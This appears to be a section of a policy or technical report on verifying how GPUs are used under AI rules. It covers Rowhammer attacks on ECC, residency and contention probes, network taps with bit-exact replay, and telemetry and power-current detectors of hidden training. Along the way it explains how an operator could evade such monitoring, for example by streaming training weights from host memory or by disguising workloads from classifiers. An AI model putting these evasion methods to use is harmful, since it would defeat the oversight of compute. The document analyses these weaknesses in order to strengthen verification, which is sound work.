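ECC is no longer enough on some cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 with ECC turned off. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fell in the same block. On an A6000 with ECC turned on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. They also gained administrator access to the host server. They could not test ECC on the other three models because their cloud provider did not let them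 turn it on.

It is less clear whether datacentre GPUs are at risk. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the A100 as an open question. Lin and colleagues write that the A100's error correction would not stop the attack if three bits flipped in the same block. But they saw no flips on any of the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 GPUs they tested. An inspector checking H100s therefore has less reason to worry than a customer renting part of an A6000.

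NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network for shared research computing, NVIDIA advises operators to combine ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can access. NVIDIA also recommends using datacentre products where security matters most, monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how tenants share GPUs. The researchers' advice is stricter. The Next Web reports them as saying that tenants who don't trust each other should not share a physical GPU.

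Error monitoring can miss bit flips. Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that some triple flips cause wrong data without any warning. On a vulnerable card, a flip in the inspector's challenge data would change the digest and make an honest company fail the residency check. A customer who gained control of the host could also tamper with any checking software there without the company knowing.

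ECC also reduces how much memory the inspector can fill. On these GDDR6 cards it uses 6.25 percent, or 3 GB on a 48 GB A6000. If she overlooks this, she may think the company is hiding the missing 3 GB.

### What a probe reveals about honest tenants

Much like a spy's program, the inspector's probe uses small delays to gather information about other workloads. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that solve times could reveal broad patterns in what else is running. Larger models caused longer delays in their tests, so an inspector who kept every response time might learn roughly how large a company's model is and when its customers are busiest. This information could be commercially sensitive even if the company has done nothing wrong. The attacks by Nazaraliyev and Jin used much finer measurements than these puzzles provide, but they show how much more the probe could reveal if the inspector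 made it more precise.

Monfared and colleagues suggest padding response times or adding random delays, but both would make the probe less useful. If the company may add up to a second of random delay to a 10-second puzzle, the inspector has to allow for that second, and the company can use some of it for hidden work.

A better compromise would be to put a small device beside the server that is trusted by both sides. It could send the puzzles, record the individual times, and report to the inspector only whether the total for each batch of 20 solutions was within the limit. She would learn much less about the company's customers, but she would also lose the details that help distinguish a hidden model from an overheated GPU. The device could store those details in encrypted form, and both sides could agree to decrypt them only after repeated failures.

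## What a passed check says about AI training and inference

Suppose the company's H100 has passed every test so far. It is genuine and whole, the challenge data is in its memory, and its puzzle answers arrive on time. The inspector mainly wants to know whether the company is training models it hasn't declared, and none of these hardware tests measures that directly.

### What overseers want to know

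Overseers want traceability to help them enforce rules and investigate misuse. Some rules depend on how much computation went into a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Other rules might allow inference but restrict training, or allow only models that an independent body has evaluated. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, investigators may want to know which machine produced a certain output, and when.

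*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared uses of computing from undeclared ones. For declared uses, the verifier has to confirm that models and outputs were produced the way the operator says, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the verifier has to confirm that the operator has accounted for all the computing in known data centres, and that nobody has secret data centres or large, scattered collections of AI chips.

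The memory, fingerprint and contention checks mostly help to account for computing in known data centres. They can limit how much undeclared work can run there, but they reveal almost nothing about whether the declared work was what the company claimed.

An earlier proposal would have covered both with a single kind of record. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) suggested that AI chips occasionally save a hash of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would later collect these hashes from a random sample of chips. The company would have to explain each hash with a record of a training run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of that run. A large run occupies many chips for a long time, so inspectors would probably catch it even if each chip saved hashes infrequently. But this requires that the chips' owner cannot alter the firmware that saves the hashes,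 which an inspector who distrusts the GPU cannot assume.

### A server declared as inference-only

For example, the company might declare a server with eight H100s that runs an approved chatbot and does no training. Each GPU holds a copy of the chatbot's model, which has 7 billion weights and takes up 14 GB. The company keeps another 16 GB for users' conversations, and the inspector fills the remaining 50 GB with challenge data. The server then passes all her checks.

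| Passed check | What it adds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Residency check | The 50 GB was unavailable for other work when the challenges arrived | What the GPU did with the other 30 GB |
| Wipe before the job started | Old data was gone from all the memory and storage that the wipe covered | Whether the company saved a copy elsewhere, and what it loaded afterwards |
| Hardware fingerprint or attestation | The GPU's model, and with some methods the individual unit | Which programs the GPU ran |
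| Contention probe | Nothing slowed the GPU beyond the level expected for the chatbot | What the GPU ran between probes, and whether the chatbot's reported traffic was accurate |

Together, these results make it hard to keep a second large model in GPU memory, but training doesn't require keeping it there. The company could store the 112 GB needed to train a 7-billion-weight model in the server's host memory and use ordinary training libraries to send it through the GPU one layer at a time.

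The transfers need not slow the training much. Each step needs the 14 GB of weights twice, once to make predictions and once to compute the gradients by working backwards through the layers. At the peak PCIe rate, this takes 0.44 seconds. If the step covers 16,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes at least 0.68 seconds on an H100, so most of the transfers could happen during the arithmetic. The GPU needs less than half a gigabyte to hold one layer's weights, plus space for intermediate results. At night, when few users are online, these results might fit in the memory reserved for conversations.

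The inspector could make this harder by also filling most of the host memory, since a small chatbot needs little. The company could then stream the data from another server. A 400-gigabit network card would deliver the weights twice in 0.56 seconds, which is still less time than the arithmetic takes. A contention probe might detect the extra arithmetic, but only if the inspector knows how busy the chatbot really was.

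How much this matters depends on the rule being enforced. At 40 percent of its peak rate, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the eight GPUs training secretly for eight hours a night would take almost 300 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, whereas 10,000 GPUs would take 87 nights. An inspector who enforces a limit on very large training runs can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about each server. A ban on all training is much harder to enforce, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can be quick. This server could fine-tune the chatbot on 100 million tokens in about 22 minutes.

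### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

A secretly trained model is of little use to the company until it leaves the server or starts answering requests. Cankaya therefore proposes placing network taps, devices that copy passing data, on the links between a group of servers and the outside world. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes. The company stores the traffic and a manifest of the work that produced it.

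The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random. The company must feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers on its premises. These computers confirm that the data fits the hashes, repeat the computation and report whether the result agrees with the manifest. They can also screen the text for forbidden uses. The company, the inspector and a third party would each supply some of the computers, and no result would leave unless they all agreed. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would let the company see everything the inspector receives.

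*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to an entire data centre. Their gateway also removes places where the company could hide messages. It overwrites unused or arbitrary fields in network packets with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and it evens out the packets' timing. The design had not been built as of April 2026, but the researchers expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

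The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden training from getting out, though the training itself could still run. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit other escape routes, such as radio signals and power lines, to less than a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, 14 GB of weights would take three and a half years to get out. A 40 MB set of added weights from a small fine-tuning job would take less than four days, so the defence is much better against large models than against small modifications.

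The position of the taps also matters. For inference, Cankaya suggests putting them on a boundary around each group of a few hundred GPUs. If the company streamed training data between two servers inside that boundary, the traffic would never reach a tap. Monitoring training would require a much larger boundary or taps on the very fast links between GPUs.

Repeating a chatbot's work is only convincing if the results match. Rounding differences have made this difficult, because a verifier who accepts approximate matches gives a dishonest operator some freedom to change the computation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of these differences are predictable. Unmodified serving software gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things stayed the same:

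- the GPU model
- the weights and their number format
- the software versions
- the way the operator divides the model among GPUs
- the batch size, or number of requests that the GPU processes together.

The exception was a program for compressed weights, which added numbers in an unpredictable order. Of the five, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the company would need to log just one extra number for each pass through the model.

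The inspector doesn't need the same kind of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of the L40, L40S, A100 and H100 GPUs. It predicted the results of individual parts of a 4-billion-weight model and of one complete pass through it. Cankaya did not optimise the program for speed, which limits how much work an inspector could repeat with it.

An exact match is strong evidence that the approved model produced a given answer, but weaker evidence that the GPU was doing nothing else. An undeclared request in the same batch often changes the rounding of the declared ones, but some batch sizes gave identical results. Different cards of the same model also gave identical results, so a match can't show which GPU did the work. The inspector would use the position of the tap and the time the hash arrived to tie an answer to a place and time. This narrows the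 source down to a group of servers, but she still depends on the company's manifest to identify the exact GPU.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks without a failure give 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false, however many records there are. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its private data, might eventually replace the sealed computers. An existing system takes about 803 seconds of GPU time to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could complete about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the 0.1 percent limit would fall to 0.028 percent at the same confidence. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't yet reproduce the GPU's rounding exactly.

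These percentages apply only to work that the company has recorded. If the chatbot's records account for 60 percent of what a GPU could have done in a day, sampling them cannot show what happened in the other 40 percent.

### Counters, current and power

Training a model takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running it, which affects how a GPU uses power and memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier meant to recognise training from nine standard GPU readings taken once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

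They then invented ways to disguise training and improved the classifier over five rounds. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on several GPUs, even when it had not been trained on that kind of disguise. When the disguises came from someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it detected between 43 and 87 percent of those it had not been trained on. The streamed training in the inference-only server might be easy to recognise, because it would keep the PCIe connection unusually busy.

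About 3 percent of the readings taken when no training was running caused false alarms. If the inspector judged 10,000 GPUs every 30 seconds at that rate, she would get about 880,000 false alarms a day, so she would have to look for GPUs with persistently high scores. The readings also come from the company's machine, and Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if hardware protects the counters, signs the readings and guards the monitoring program against changes.

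A sensor on the GPU's power cable does not rely on the company's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current of an H200 ten million times a second and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. One way of disguising the workload reduced the detection rate to between 48 and 88 percent, but an additional rule raised it to at least 98 percent.

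Both classifiers learn from examples of forbidden work, so they may miss work that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead trains a detector only on permitted work, and the detector flags anything different. This suits the inference-only server well, since the company has already declared what the server should be doing.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 during idle periods, inference and training. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it also caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

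The detection results are impressive, but the false-alarm rate is very uncertain. Most of the 8.8 hours were idle time, and only about 28 minutes were inference. Zero alarms in 28 minutes is consistent with a true rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour, which would be unworkable across thousands of GPUs. Kimpson also used only one model, with 168 million weights, which is far smaller than the company's chatbot. None of the disguises adapted to the detector.

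The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. In another test, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included a kind of work that the detector had never learned. It then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Training mixed into the recordings can have the same effect, so the inspector should watch the server while she records it. She should also occasionally run training that closely resembles permitted work, to confirm that the detector still reacts. Obvious training is a weaker test because it can trigger an alarm even when the detector misses better-hidden training.

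An alarm from this detector means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Non-AI programs set it off almost constantly, as did a training run that discarded every update and so never changed the model.

Knowing that undeclared work took place is also different from knowing how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power meter could miss on an A100. If declared work uses a share h of the GPU's capacity, then the hidden work, measured against the GPU's full capacity, can be no larger than the smaller of

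h × (r_max − r_min) / r_hidden + b  and  (1 − h) × γ

The first limit comes from energy, where r_max and r_min are the most and least energy a declared operation can use, r_hidden is the least a hidden one can use, and b allows for uncertainty about the GPU's idle power. The second limit comes from the time left over, where γ is how much faster the GPU can run the hidden work's number format.

On the A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers involved. A hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51 picojoules and could run twice as fast. With b at about 0.26, the two limits meet when declared work uses 42 percent of the GPU. In this worst case, the meter can't rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the GPU could complete in the entire period at 16 bits. This upper bound may be out of reach in practice, but researchers hid work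 equal to 0.41 of the GPU's capacity in a real test.

The bound falls to 0.059 if we assume that the inspector repeats the declared work, knows the GPU's clock speed, and faces hidden work similar to the language-model computations that were measured. No deployable method yet gives an outside inspector the clock speed. Power measurements alone are therefore a poor way to enforce a limit on training operations, though they could usefully supplement repeated samples of the declared work.

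Large training runs may be easier to recognise from a building's total power use. Their GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this pattern and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day. In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. However, one workload accounted for 90 percent of the simulated AI power, so the method would probably miss a single server in a large building.

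Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes adding a small open-source monitoring chip to future GPUs, beneath the stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The chip would observe traffic to and from GPU memory and could save snapshots, record instructions or check random parts of a computation. This resembles Shavit's idea but doesn't require trusting the main GPU chip. The monitoring chip should also record streamed weights that stay in memory only briefly. The design has no test results yet, and it could not help with H100s already in use.

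### What should follow a failed check

A failed check doesn't show whether the company cheated or something broke, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem, but some failures are clearer than others. If the company can't produce the traffic behind a hash, or produces data that doesn't match it, Cankaya would treat that as an outright failure by the company. If repeating the computation gives a different answer, the manifest may be false or the equipment may be faulty. If the sealed computers produce different results, they release none of them, and the discrepancy needs investigation.

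Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. Cankaya doesn't specify the agreed steps of that inquiry. For the inference-only server, they might be as follows.

1. Both sides preserve their records, and the inspector sends extra challenges at random times.
2. The company explains the alarm and submits its records for that period to the sealed computers.
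3. If the records don't explain it, technicians from both sides run the declared workload on the server to see whether the alarm returns.
4. If the cause is still unclear, an agreed laboratory examines the GPU and drives.

Each step exposes more of the company's confidential information, so most false alarms should end at the first or second step. Each step also needs a deadline, or the company could delay the inquiry until the evidence was gone. The inspector's equipment could be rigged to leak secret information one bit at a time through deliberate faults, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults.

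The checks don't have to be perfect to discourage cheating. Cankaya draws on the idea of a covert adversary, developed by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary will cheat only if it expects to remain undetected. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

In the earlier example, 10,000 GPUs needed 87 nights to reach 10²⁵ operations. If the inspector has an independent 5 percent chance of detecting the training each night, the company has about a 1.2 percent chance of finishing undetected. Far fewer checks can occur during a 22-minute fine-tuning job, so repeated checking deters it much less.

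Deterrence also fails if the company no longer cares about being caught, and a capable government could practise on a copy of the monitoring system until it found a reliable way around it. Cankaya therefore proposes using several independent kinds of evidence, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them every time.

### Hardware that nobody has declared

This monitoring covers only known hardware. The company could pass every check on its declared servers and train the forbidden model in a building the inspector doesn't know about. No test of a declared GPU can rule this out, and Cankaya and colleagues state that hidden data centres are outside the scope of their gateway.

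Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate goal. They suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, supplemented by satellite images. These methods are available sooner than most technical ones, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Whether whistleblowing works, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

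Larger computing operations are harder to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full power, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, though power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from scientific computing. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, where such signs are most likely to appear.

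Monitoring known hardware is still worthwhile, because it forces a cheater to obtain and hide a second fleet of GPUs instead of using the ones it already has. This argument is weaker for a country that makes its own advanced chips or acquired many GPUs before anyone began tracking them.

### What the law requires

Ansari's April 2026 survey found that AI rules in the EU, the United States and the UK relied on companies to report their own computing. None of the three had set up an independent technical way to confirm the figures. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to a model's entire training. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models by agreement with their developers, without a legal mandate.

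The United States had more detailed requirements from 2023 until January 2025, when the government revoked Executive Order 14110. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster would need roughly 100,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit rate to reach that speed.

US export controls restrict chips based on their performance. According to Ansari, the controls rely on authorities to confirm who uses the chips after the sale and to detect diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either.

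Laws, export rules and voluntary accords adopted after April 2026 may go further, so we can't tell from the survey whether anyone now has to provide evidence about individual GPUs. Of the existing evidence, Ansari considers cloud companies' billing records the easiest to use, because they show which types of chip a customer rented and for how long. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers has no such records.
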